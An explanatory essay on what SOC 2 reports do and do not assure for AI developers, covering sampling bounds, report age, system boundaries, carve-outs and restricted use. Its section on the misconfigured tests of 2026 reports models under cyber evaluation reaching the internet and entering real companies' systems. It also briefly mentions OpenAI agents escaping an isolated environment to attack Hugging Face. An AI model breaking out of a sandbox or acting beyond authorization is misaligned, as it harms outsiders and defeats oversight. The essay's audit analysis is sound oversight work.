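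A-LIGN, the firm that examined ANS, explains in *Can You “Fail” a SOC 2 Examination?* that auditors weigh deviations individually and together. According to Schellman, auditors give a qualified or adverse opinion when deviations prevent the company from meeting its commitments under the criteria. Pierce (2018), in *SOC Qualified Opinions & What they Mean for Your Organization*, notes that poorly designed controls can lead to a qualification in either type of report, while poorly operated controls can do so only in a Type II. He called qualified opinions "quite common", but he is an auditor and may have been reassuring prospective clients.

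Suppose one of the 25 changes was an emergency repair that a manager reviewed the next day. AAFCPAs suggests asking whether such an incident was isolated, whether the company contained its effects, and whether another control compensated for it. Here the answers are reassuring, so the auditor would probably report an exception but leave her opinion unqualified. If instead nine of the 25 changes had no approval, and they were spread over several teams and months, she would need a strong compensating control to avoid a qualification. Under the PCAOB's test, such a control must be precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. A yearly meeting about software quality wouldn't pass, but a daily check that finds and reverses unapproved changes might.

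The auditor gave ANS an unqualified opinion even though the handbook control failed in every case sampled. This is understandable, because the company had several other controls under the same criterion, including background checks and a rule that new employees acknowledge the handbook when they join, and the auditor found no exceptions in those. An unsigned handbook form also adds little security risk. Management's explanation that "gaps often occur due to sickness and maternity" is less convincing, since these can hardly account for all 25 employees sampled. The auditor states in its letter that the examination did not cover management's response, so customers should read such explanations as the company's own view.

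### What a clean sample can support

How much should a customer conclude from 25 tickets with no exceptions? The calculation below is an illustration and not an AICPA rule.

Let *p* be the share of all changes that lacked approval. A randomly chosen change then has a chance of 1 − *p* of being in order. If the auditor draws *n* changes from a large population, the chance that all of them are in order is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, so a clean sample is evidence against high failure rates. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the sample at confidence level *c*, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − *c* and solve for *p*:

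upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

| Random samples, all clean | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 63% |
| 10 | 21% | 26% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 230 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The 8.8 percent for 25 samples is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the actual rate may well be zero. If 8.8 percent of the changes had lacked approval, a sample of 25 would have contained no exceptions only one time in ten. But 8.8 percent of 1,840 changes is about 160, so the auditor can't rule out that engineers deployed well over a hundred changes without approval. With the same one-in-ten threshold, two exceptions in the sample would raise the bound to about 20 percent.

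A bound of 8.8 percent is good enough for many purposes. Most changes to a billing page are harmless, and the auditor also has other evidence, such as the branch protection setting. The bound is much less reassuring where a single failure could be disastrous. The auditor would need about 230 clean samples to lower the bound to 1 percent.

Sampling is also bad at finding short lapses. If the company made the same number of changes every week and branch protection was off for one week out of 26, a random sample of 25 changes would include none from that week about 38 percent of the time. An engineer could do a lot of damage in a week. The auditor would be more likely to catch the lapse by reading the log of changes to the branch protection setting.

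### Access reviews and release decisions

Sampling suits some controls at a frontier developer well. If managers review the list of people with access to each of 40 storage systems every month, they carry out 480 reviews a year, and the auditor can sample them as she samples software changes or, in the Cloud Security Alliance's example, the accounts of departed employees. If a developer reviews access to a single system once a quarter, the auditor has only four reviews a year to examine.

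A developer decides to release a major model only a few times a year, so sampling these decisions would be pointless and the auditor should examine every one made in the period. For each, she could check that the safety test reports existed before the executive signed the approval, that the executive had the authority to sign, and that the company deployed the same version of the model that it had tested. These decisions closely fit the PCAOB's list of factors that make a control riskier and so call for more evidence, such as reliance on an individual rather than an automated process, changes in key personnel, and the complexity and significance of the judgments involved.

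Examining every case avoids sampling error, so it gives stronger evidence of what happened in the period than a sample does, even when there are only three cases. If the auditor finds that all three approvals were in order, the failure rate for the period was zero, provided that her list was complete and she read the records correctly. If she samples 25 change tickets and finds no problems, she still has no direct evidence about the other 1,815 changes.

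The three releases provide much weaker evidence about the fourth. If we treat them as random draws from a continuing process, the table gives an upper bound of 54 percent, at 90 percent confidence, on the rate at which the developer breaks its own procedure. A developer that broke it on a third of its releases would still get three in a row right about 30 percent of the time.

The 54 percent figure is not a forecast. It is too pessimistic in that it leaves out everything else the auditor knows. For example, the developer's systems may block deployment until the right person has signed. But it is also too optimistic, because the next release isn't a random draw from the same process as the last three. The model may be more capable, a different executive may be in charge, and a competitor may have announced a rival product the week before. An approval procedure is most likely to fail under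 that kind of pressure, which may not have arisen during the period.

The auditor also can't make up for the small number of releases by splitting each one into 30 steps and counting 90 clean samples, because the steps within a release are not independent. For example, an executive in a hurry may skip ten of them at once.

If the developer released no major model during the period, the auditor can't test the operation of the release control at all. AAFCPAs regards areas where testing was not possible as normal in a SOC report. But a customer who skims the table for exceptions might not notice that the control she cares about most never had to operate. (Whether a release that followed the procedure was also a safe one is a separate question.)

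### How old the evidence is

Type II reports cover periods of varying length. Plante Moran considers six to 12 months common, while Wolf & Company says the period is usually 12 months but can range from six to 18. The travel company ATPI (2025) published a Type II report that covers only three months, from December 2024 to February 2025.

The PCAOB notes that testing a control over a longer period provides more evidence that it works. Testing closer to the date that matters also provides more evidence, and an auditor has to balance the two. In three months, a weekly control operates about 13 times and a quarterly one once, and an annual risk assessment may not take place at all. A common compromise is to start with a short period and then lengthen it. ANS (2023) covers six months, from February to July 2023, and ANS (2024) covers the following 12. The period of the 2025 report starts the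 day after that, so there are no gaps between the three.

Even so, customers always read about controls as they operated in the past. The last of these periods ended on July 31, 2025, and the auditor signed the report on October 13, almost 11 weeks later. On the same timetable, the next report would arrive in October 2026. A customer who read the old report the day before would be relying on tests of how controls had operated 14 to 26 months earlier. This is normal for annual reporting. Mango Practice's *Mango 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), which was on the software company's website in August 2026, covers a period that ended in November 2025.

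The auditor provides little assurance about the time since then. Under the Australian standard, she asks whether the company knows of any later events that would change her report, but only up to the day she signs it, and she has no duty to do anything after that. ANS's auditor also warned against applying the report's conclusions to future periods, because conditions may change and people may become less careful about following procedures.

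Companies commonly cover the time since a report's period ended with a bridge letter, in which management tells customers that, as far as it knows, its controls have not changed materially, or describes the changes. The auditor doesn't sign the letter or test what it says, so a customer who accepts it is in the position of an auditor who relies on inquiry alone. In a financial audit, when an auditor tests a control in September but has to report on it as of December, the PCAOB requires her to consider what further evidence she needs for the remaining months. Inquiry may be enough if the risk is low, but the auditor has to make that judgment, whereas the company makes it when it issues a bridge letter.

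Year-old evidence may be good enough for payroll software, but for a frontier developer it depends on the control. The rules on who can open the claim letters may stay the same through several generations of models, and last year's tests of them would still be worth reading. Tests of release decisions would go out of date sooner. If a developer released a major model every September, January and May and reported on the same timetable as ANS, its auditor would examine three releases in the 12-month period. By the day before the next report, the developer would have released four more, and the insurer would probably be using a model that did not exist when the auditor did her tests.

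The auditor examined the release process and not a particular model, so some of the assurance extends to a new model that goes through the same process. But the insurer has only the developer's word that the process is still the same. Reporting every six months, with the same delay in signing, would reduce the maximum age of the latest evidence from about 14 months to about eight and a half. Each report would then cover only one or two releases.

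### What continuous monitoring would add

Many companies already use software that connects to their cloud systems, collects evidence automatically and checks hundreds of technical settings around the clock. For frequent, well-recorded controls, this improves on sampling. A program can compare all 1,840 deployed changes with their approvals and flag every mismatch. It would also detect within minutes that someone had turned off the branch protection in March. A company could share some of the results with customers every week, which would make bridge letters less important.

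The auditor still has to find out what the software covers. KPMG points out that a tool may confirm that encryption is on for the databases it monitors, but someone has to establish that it monitors all the relevant ones. If an engineer at the AI company copied the claim letters to a forgotten storage system, the dashboard could still show no problem. The tool may also show that it sent an alert even though nobody acted on it. AAFCPAs notes that a dashboard can show 100 pieces of evidence for a control, but the auditor has to decide whether they are the right 100. The company usually chooses and configures the tool, so an auditor who copies the results into her report without checking them has mostly repeated the company's claims about itself.

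For major releases, monitoring software could promptly show whether the required executive signed before deployment and whether the files in use are the ones the developer tested. A customer would no longer have to wait a year to learn that a developer had skipped a step. But there would still be few major releases, so the record would still be short. The software also wouldn't show whether the executive read the test reports before she signed.

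## System boundaries, carve-outs and the customer's share of the controls

An auditor's opinion applies only to the system in the company's description. If an AI company's description covers only its model service, the auditor has no reason to visit its research lab, even if anyone there can copy files.

### Drawing the boundary

The company draws the boundary by naming a service and identifying what it uses to provide that service. For the service that summarizes claim letters, this would include the servers that run the model, the storage system that holds the letters, the engineers who maintain both, and the procedures they follow. Because the boundary depends on the service rather than on how the company is organized, only part of an engineer's work may fall inside it.

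The AICPA wrote its description criteria for preparing the description and also for evaluating it, so the auditor checks the company's narrative against them. There are nine criteria, and together they require the company to disclose:

- the services it provides, its main commitments to customers and the system requirements;
- the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that make up the system;
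- the trust services criteria that apply, its controls, and any criterion it considers irrelevant, with the reason;
- the controls it expects customers to run;
- the suppliers whose controls it depends on, and how the report treats them;
- certain security incidents;
- in a Type II report, significant changes during the period.

The audit firm Linford & Co says readers should learn what goes into the system, what the system does with it and what comes out, in detail that varies with the company's size.

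The company only has to disclose incidents that resulted from poorly designed or failed controls, or that caused a significant failure to meet its commitments. Both tests cover only the system in the description, so a theft from the research lab might meet neither.

The criteria also don't require a list of everything outside the boundary. The auditor should object if the company leaves out something the service needs, such as the storage system with the letters, because the description would then be misleading. But she has no grounds to object if it leaves out a lab that the service doesn't depend on. A customer has to work out that the report doesn't cover the lab from the fact that the description never mentions it.

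### Carve-outs and assumed controls

Most companies rely on suppliers for part of their service. A supplier is a subservice organization if the company needs the supplier's controls to meet its own commitments. For example, a cloud provider whose guards prevent unauthorized access to the disks is a subservice organization, but a firm that delivers office furniture is not.

The company can treat a subservice organization in two ways. Under the carve-out method, as Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts* defines it, the company describes what the supplier does but leaves out the supplier's controls, and the auditor doesn't test them. Under the inclusive method, the company describes those controls and the auditor tests them along with the company's own. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a compliance vendor's guide, says companies don't commonly use the inclusive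 method. This is unsurprising, because the supplier would have to sign its own assertion and let another company's auditor test its controls.

A carve-out excludes a supplier's controls from the examination, but the company must still supervise the supplier and state what kinds of controls it assumed the supplier would run. The AICPA calls these assumed controls complementary subservice organization controls. For example, an AI company might assume that its cloud provider admits only authorized staff to the data centers. Carbone's *SOC 2 Controls List* notes that the company's own control is then to review the provider's SOC report. That review remains within the examination, so the auditor can test whether the company did it.

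Complementary user entity controls are the customer's share of the controls. The AI company can't know when one of the insurer's claims handlers resigns, so it assumes that the insurer will close her account. The insurer also has to keep its access key for the model secret. An AI company might go further and assume that its customers watch for misuse by their own users. This may be reasonable if only the customer knows who those users are, but it would be a poor substitute for a check that the AI company could run itself.

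The auditor concludes that the company's controls gave reasonable assurance on the assumption that suppliers and customers ran the controls assigned to them, but she doesn't test whether they did. So an insurer that never closes its former employees' accounts can't rely on the opinion for protection against those employees.

### A chain of three clean reports

Now suppose the insurer buys a claims application from a software vendor. The application sends each letter to the AI company's model, which runs on machines that the AI company rents from a cloud provider. All three suppliers have Type II reports. The vendor carves out the AI company, and the AI company carves out the cloud provider.

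| Control | Who runs it | Whose auditor can test it | Who merely assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and locks at the data center | Cloud provider | Cloud provider's | AI company |
| Limits on which engineers can open stored letters | AI company | AI company's | Vendor |
| Safekeeping of the access key for the model | Vendor | Vendor's | AI company |
| Choosing how long the AI company keeps the letters | Vendor | Vendor's, if the vendor lists it as a control | AI company |
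| Closing the accounts of claims handlers who leave | Insurer | Nobody's | Vendor |

The chain can fail even though every control has an owner. The vendor has promised the insurer that no copy of a letter will be kept for more than 30 days. The AI company keeps letters for a year unless the customer chooses a shorter period, and its description lists that choice among the customer's controls. The vendor's staff overlooked the setting and wrote in their own description that they assume the AI company deletes letters within 30 days.

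The vendor's auditor finds that the vendor deletes its own copies on time and that a manager signed off on the yearly review of the AI company's report. The AI company's auditor finds that the company deletes letters after a year, as the customer's setting specifies. The cloud provider's auditor finds that nobody can recover deleted files. None of the three auditors records an exception, even though the AI company keeps every letter 11 months longer than the vendor promised.

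All three opinions may be literally correct. The vendor's auditor made its conclusion conditional on the AI company deleting the letters within 30 days, which the company had never committed to do. She could have found the problem by comparing the vendor's assumptions with the AI company's list of customer controls, but not by checking only for the manager's signature.

Gaps can arise in other ways. The vendor may be using an experimental feature that the AI company left out of its description. The cloud provider's audit period may have ended in September and the AI company's in December, leaving three months in which no auditor tested the locks on the data center. The legal commentary site Mondaq suggests that customers ask whether a report covers or carves out the services they depend on, and whether the supplier has taken on new vendors since. Here the insurer would have to ask about the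 AI company as well as the vendor, although it has no contract with the AI company and may have no right to see its report.

### What a frontier developer's report could leave out

A frontier developer trains models on large computing clusters, experiments on them, uses some of them only internally, and hires outside firms to produce training data and test the models. Customers never deal with these activities directly, and a report on the customer-facing service could leave them all out. Whether it should leave out a given activity depends mainly on whether that activity can affect the service or the customers' data.

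Training clusters are the clearest problem, because copies of a model's weights may exist both there and on the servers that customers use. An auditor who examines only those servers may find excellent controls even though the weights could be stolen from the training cluster. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model providers to confirm that independent audits cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. It also wants audits to account for material changes, such as a new model architecture. An auditor can't infer this coverage from the existence of a SOC 2 report.

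It is harder to decide whether research environments and internal models belong in the system. If researchers work only with public text on separate machines, the insurer has little reason to care about their access rules. But if an unreleased model writes code for the company's engineers and can log in to the live service, it could open the claim letters. The company should then include the model in the system, even if it never sells it, for the same reason that it includes an engineer with the same access.

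The same reasoning applies to data contractors, who write or rate example answers for training. They can stay outside the boundary if they see only invented examples, but if the developer sends them real conversations to rate, they may be handling the insurer's letters.

A developer that shares secrets with an outside evaluator depends on the evaluator's controls, which the developer's own auditor may never see. Evaluators may receive confidential information about unreleased models and access to the models themselves, sometimes without the usual safeguards. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

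A developer's system description determines which of these activities its report covers. Public statements about how a developer separates its systems are useful, but they don't establish what the report covers. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. A customer can infer that the letters were probably safe from those tests, but can't tell from the statement whether any auditor examined the separation.

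### The misconfigured tests of 2026

The incidents behind Anthropic's statement are examples of what can happen outside such a boundary. To test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, developers give them fictional targets in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. In several tests in 2026, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models entered the systems of real companies.

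| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| When the incidents happened | January 2026, and from April | Not given in Meta's first statement | May 2026 |
| Outside organizations entered | Three in the first disclosure, others in a later one | One | Three |
| How the developer found out | Its own review of test records | Irregular told it | Irregular told it |
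| When the public found out | July 30 and September 9 | Early August | September 18 |

ComplexDiscovery identifies Irregular, a security-testing firm founded in 2023, as the operator of the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in one involving OpenAI. OpenAI, too, says that Irregular had intended to isolate the tests from the internet.

Anthropic also took part in the testing. It wrote the instructions that told the models they had no internet access, and it held enough of the test records to review 141,006 runs afterwards. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew about it at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs.

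Meta put the responsibility more directly on its supplier. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz quote a Meta spokesman who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular confirmed to them that this was the same problem as in Anthropic's tests.

Google was the last to disclose. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until the newspaper asked in September. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the incidents had caused no harm. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google told the three companies and worked with the testing partner to change the procedures.

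Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In one, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests, and some took actions it had not authorized.

### Would a carve-out have hidden the failures?

In a SOC 2 report on a developer's customer-facing service, a carve-out probably wouldn't have come up. The developer doesn't need Irregular's controls to keep its promises about claim letters, so Irregular wouldn't be a subservice organization. The test environment would lie outside the system. The developer's report could be accurate and carry an unqualified opinion without mentioning Irregular.

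The incident rule might not have helped either. The companies whose systems the models entered were not customers of the service, so the developer may have broken no service commitment. Irregular's statement was similarly limited, because it reported no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems", and its customers in this matter were the AI developers. A professor told The Record that the sentence was probably true as intended but that its placement could mislead readers.

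The result changes if the developer chooses a wider boundary that includes testing models before release. The developer would then depend on Irregular's controls and could carve them out. Its description would have to state the assumption that Irregular keeps its environments closed, but its auditor would not test that assumption, so the report would still not reveal the open connection.

But the auditor would still examine the developer's supervision of Irregular. She could ask who had confirmed that the environment was closed, when and how. If the developer had only the evaluator's word for it, she would have good reason to question the design of the control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defense. A competent auditor could have noticed that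 without visiting Irregular.

Under the inclusive method, she could have tested the environment directly, and checking its network settings would have been far better than sampling runs. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 25 runs would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of including one of the six. The network settings of a misconfigured environment would have shown the open connection whether or not a model had used it.

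She would also have needed a complete list of the tests. Anthropic's first review missed a set of records from tests with internet access. The company found them in August while it was collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, which covered about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. (Anthropic also concluded that the models had behaved badly, which is a separate question from who controlled the environment.)

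A developer's own security work, like an audit, can miss risks outside its scope. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, which included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort focused on the company's most valuable assets, but Anthropic says it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its models could harm other people during evaluations.

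### When a carve-out is defensible

There are still legitimate reasons for carve-outs. No auditor can examine every supplier, because every supplier has suppliers of its own. A cloud provider would not want a separate audit for every customer, and its own auditor knows its data centers better than a visiting auditor would. Carving out the provider also lets the AI company's auditor spend her time on the AI company.

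In a SOC cybersecurity examination, management is responsible for all the controls in its program, including those that third parties perform, according to the AICPA's comparison of SOC examinations in material published by the US Department of Labor (2022). The company can't carve out a supplier as it can in a SOC 2 examination. It may still limit the examination to one system or business unit, so a developer could leave its model testing out of that report too.

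For a carve-out to work, the supplier's report has to cover the service the company uses and the control the company assumes is in place, over roughly the same period. Someone at the company must also read the report, check the exceptions, and carry out the customer's share of the controls. A large cloud provider with annual Type II reports can usually make this possible. The vendor in the example had a report to read but still got it wrong, because its reviewer did no more than sign off.

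Evaluation firms are a harder case because an examination of their controls would have to cover harm to outsiders. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that leading AI labs trust to evaluate their systems. Since several developers use the same firm, a single examination could serve them all. But an opinion that Irregular protected its customers' secrets would give readers little information about whether a model under test could reach an outsider's database.

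The assumed control also needs careful wording. Irregular says a full test of a model's cyber capabilities requires internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. If so, a blanket ban on internet connections would be wrong for some tests. A better rule would require both companies to approve any connection in advance, with limits on what the model may do and someone ready to stop it.

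Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, these organizations must keep the environment off the internet, verify the configuration before each evaluation, and monitor the model while it runs. These practices are close to a list of complementary subservice organization controls, although Anthropic didn't write them for a SOC 2 report. A signed commitment doesn't prove that the evaluator follows them. If the evaluator has no suitable report of its own, the developer could inspect the environment before each test and keep the results for its auditor, or bring the evaluator into the examination under the inclusive method.

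## How AI companies use SOC 2 reports and who may rely on them

AI companies commission SOC 2 reports mainly so they can sell to other businesses. Before the insurer in the example signs a contract, its security staff will review the supplier and usually ask for the report early. People who aren't customers rarely see it, even if the company's models could harm them.

### The report in a sale

Suppose 400 businesses want to buy access to the same model, and each sends the AI company 150 questions about security. The company would have to answer 60,000 questions, most of them variants of the same few hundred, and the customers would have to take the company's word for the answers. It can instead send every customer the same SOC 2 report, which covers many of the answers and shows that an auditor has tested them.

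OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers download compliance documents, opens with the words "Start your security review". LiteLLM, which makes a tool for connecting to AI models, likewise directs customers' security teams to its SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

A supplier without its own SOC 2 report may face delays or lose the sale. Konfirmity, a compliance vendor with a commercial interest in the claim, describes stalled purchases and longer questionnaires when a company that builds on Microsoft's cloud has only Microsoft's report to show. Customers do have good reason to object, because Microsoft's auditor didn't examine what the company built on top. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?*, a trade press article on the business versions of xAI's chatbot, describes SOC 2 compliance as a requirement rather than an advantage.

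SOC 2 reports are also used in public purchasing. Texas has a program, TX-RAMP, that certifies cloud services that state agencies use. According to the program's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), Claude for Enterprise runs in an environment that has had a SOC 2 Type II assessment. A purchasing officer would still need the report itself to learn what the auditor concluded.

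Once nearly every supplier has a SOC 2 report, having one no longer helps a buyer choose between suppliers. If the buyer's purchasing form records only whether a supplier has a report, a supplier with a qualified opinion on one minor product gets the same credit as one with an unqualified opinion on everything it sells.

### What six AI companies say they have

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI all say they have a Type II report or claim "compliance" with one, but they publish very different amounts of detail. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page names the auditors and gives a timetable, while OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products in scope. Microsoft has separate *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* pages for its cloud platform, Azure, and its office software, Office 365. Anthropic and Mistral AI mention SOC 2 briefly in help articles, and xAI does so in an FAQ titled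 *Security*.

In the table, "not stated" means these public pages don't give the information. A customer may be able to find it in the report itself.

| Company and date of information | Type and categories | Products | Period | Auditor | How to get a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Type II: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Business products, including the API, Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | Not stated | Log in to the trust portal |
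| Anthropic, July 2026 | Type I and Type II; categories not stated | Commercial products, such as the API and Claude for Work | Not stated | Not stated | Request it through the trust portal |
| Google Cloud, August 2026 | Type II; categories not stated | Many cloud services, including Gemini Enterprise and Gemini Code Assist | 12 months, with a new report every quarter | Ernst & Young and Coalfire | Request it through Compliance Reports Manager |
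| Microsoft (Azure), July 2025 | Type II: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality | Azure, Dynamics 365, Power Platform and some Microsoft 365 services | 12 months, ending each March 31 and September 30 | Not stated | Service Trust Portal |
| Microsoft (Office 365), April 2026 | Type II: all five categories; also a mid-year Type I for new services | Office 365 services | October 1 to September 30 | Not stated | Service Trust Portal, with a subscription or free trial |
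| Mistral AI, September 2026 | Type II; categories not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Request it through the trust center |
| xAI, May 2026 | Type II; categories not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Trust center, for customers with a signed confidentiality agreement |

OpenAI's report covers the privacy category and the Azure report covers processing integrity, but neither covers both. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, so the insurer could buy similar technology from either company and get assurance on different subjects. Privacy is probably the more useful category for letters full of diagnoses, since processing integrity may not cover whether a summary is true.

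How often a company gets a new report also affects how old its customers' evidence is. Google expects to issue the report for the year to July 31 in late September and the next one in late December, so the last audited period ended at most about five months ago. For Azure, the maximum is about seven and a half months, because Microsoft gets a new report every six months and needs about six weeks to publish it. OpenAI's last two reports covered six and 12 months. If it continues with annual reports, its customers will sometimes have to rely on evidence that is more than a year old.

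OpenAI and Google list the services in scope but not the model versions. A customer can therefore check that "API Platform" is covered, but not whether the auditor saw the release of the model behind it. Coverage can also depend on the type of account. Anthropic's statement applies to its commercial products but not to its consumer plans, or to its programming tool Claude Code when used through a consumer plan. If an insurer's claims handler pastes a letter into her personal Claude account, the insurer can't assume that the report covers that use.

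xAI's customers should also check which company the report names. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and rebranded it in July, as reported in Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). According to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk announced another name in October. The company's public security page, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, didn't mention SOC 2 in November. This doesn't show that the report has lapsed, since the earlier page sends customers to a private trust center for such details. Zof, a small AI vendor, gives its own prospective customers sensible advice: check the entity, scope and period in a report before drawing conclusions from it.

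### How the companies describe their reports

OpenAI writes that an independent auditor evaluated its products "to confirm that our controls align with industry standards". The auditor used the AICPA's criteria and OpenAI's own commitments as benchmarks, but this wording suggests a comparison with the rest of the industry. "To confirm" is also strange wording, because the examination could have had the opposite result.

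OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type 2 under "Our accreditations", but a SOC 2 report is not an accreditation. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that the company's practices align with the "SOC 2 Type 2 Trust Services Criteria", but the criteria are the same for Type 1 and Type 2 reports. OpenAI words this best in its product list, which says that auditors assess its controls against the applicable frameworks and that a product is in scope if those controls cover it.

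Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports in an article about "certifications". Mistral AI writes that it "complies with" SOC 2 Type II, and xAI calls itself "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant". The AICPA objects to these terms. A careful version would be: "An independent accounting firm has examined our controls over the API for the year to June 30 and given an unqualified opinion on security." None of the six companies states on the pages in the table whether its latest opinion was unqualified.

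Google comes close to careful wording when it describes an outside party "attesting to a set of assertions made by Google Cloud about its controls". But it also uses "attestations" for bridge letters, which its own management writes. Microsoft more clearly calls its bridge letters "self-attestations" that aren't based on an auditor's examination.

Microsoft also tells customers to expect some exceptions and explains where to find management's responses. The company decides which services and categories the auditor examines, although it says it does not control the "investigative scope" of the Office 365 examination. That claim is true if it means that the auditor chooses the tests.

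Loose wording about a SOC 2 report does little harm to a buyer who gets the report and reads it, but people with no right to the report have to rely on the company's wording. When Microsoft (2024) announced a SOC 2 "certification" for Security Copilot, the only two commenters on the post wanted to know where the report was.

### What AI buyers ask in addition

The insurer will have some questions that a payroll processor's customers wouldn't think to ask, such as whether the AI company will train its models on the claim letters, how long it keeps them, and whether it sends them to another company's model. Customers ask Mistral AI similar questions often enough that its *Trust, Security, Compliance* help pages include articles on training, opting out and storage times. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, an unsigned template for buyers, starts with requests for the latest Type II report and any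 bridge letter, followed by questions about training data and outside processors.

Training is a particular worry because a model can reproduce passages it learned from, and deleting the original text doesn't remove what the model has learned. xAI promises not to train on text sent through its API without explicit permission. It keeps requests and answers for 30 days in case it needs to investigate misuse, then deletes them automatically. OpenAI lets qualifying organizations choose how long it keeps their data. On its API they can opt for zero data retention, which generally means the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them.

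A SOC 2 report can help the insurer check such promises. A promise not to train on customers' letters is a service commitment, and the auditor could test whether the people and programs that assemble training data have access to the letters. But the insurer has to look for this control in the table of tests, because the AI company may have made the promise in a contract without describing any control that enforces it.

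Vendors that use other companies' models have begun to publish evidence about those companies. The AI vendor Nomic offers its own SOC 2 report along with documents on zero data retention with OpenAI, Anthropic and the search company Exa. Such a document would have helped in the example of the three clean reports, in which the vendor's staff overlooked the retention setting. It would have shown what the two companies had agreed, but not whether the AI company deleted the letters.

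Some vendors also pass on their suppliers' reports. Salesforce, which sells business software, makes OpenAI's report available to its customers on its compliance website, so a business with no contract with OpenAI may still be able to read it. The version on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI covers January to June 2025, and OpenAI has since issued a newer one. Indirect customers should therefore check whether they have the latest report.

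### Restricted use and confidentiality

Auditors restrict who may use a SOC 2 report. Most of these reports are private, but the evaluation organization METR has put one on its public website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type I report on the platform where it runs its tests of AI models. The auditor, Insight Assurance, intends it solely for:

- METR's management;
- users of the platform, and business partners exposed to risks from interacting with it;
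- prospective users and business partners;
- practitioners who provide services to users and partners;
- regulators.

The auditor expects readers to understand the service, the criteria, the limits of internal control, and the controls that suppliers and customers must carry out. An AI developer that gives METR access to an unreleased model, for example, is clearly a suitable reader, because METR's system description covers sensitive information about such models.

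The restriction makes sense because a reader who doesn't know what a carve-out is could easily conclude that the auditor had inspected the data centers. Many customers misread SAS 70 reports in much the same way. The restriction presumably also protects auditors against claims from strangers who relied on a report for something it didn't cover.

A report can be public even if its use is restricted. Anyone can read METR's report, though the auditor warns outsiders not to rely on it. Companies usually keep reports secret through a separate agreement with the reader. xAI requires one, and Microsoft makes visitors to its portal accept a non-disclosure agreement before opening some of the documents. Microsoft also lets only subscribers and free-trial users download Office 365 reports. It attributes this rule to "AICPA requirements", although a trial user may know nothing about internal control.

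The terms for OpenAI's report on Salesforce's website are much stricter than the auditor's restriction in METR's report. A customer may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for itself and its affiliates, and may show it only to employees who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements. The customer needs OpenAI's written consent to disclose the report to anyone else, unless the law compels disclosure. In that case, it must notify OpenAI in advance where the law allows and help if OpenAI wants to contest the disclosure.

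Suppose an exception in the report worries the insurer's staff. METR's auditor included regulators among the permitted users, but under OpenAI's terms the insurer couldn't volunteer the report to a regulator without OpenAI's consent, though whistleblower laws might override the terms in some cases. The insurer also couldn't warn another insurer that was about to sign the same contract.

These agreements don't always keep reports private. An Azure report for the year to September 2024 is on another company's public website. According to this copy, Deloitte & Touche gave Microsoft an unqualified opinion and found three exceptions in its tests.

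### People who never bought the model

Restricting the report to customers works fairly well for customers. If the insurer doesn't want 200 engineers to be able to open its letters, it can ask the AI company to reduce the number, put a limit in the contract or buy from a competitor. The company wants to keep its customers, so it has a reason to improve its controls even if nobody else sees the report. The patients can't read the report, but the insurer is responsible for their information and would suffer if it leaked, so its interests partly overlap with theirs.

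Someone could fall ill because a stranger used the model to help make a biological weapon. She didn't choose the AI company and has no contract to cancel. The insurer's security staff weren't looking after her interests, since their job was to protect the letters. The auditor didn't write the report for her, because she isn't a user, a business partner or a regulator. Market pressure from customers may do very little to reduce her risk.

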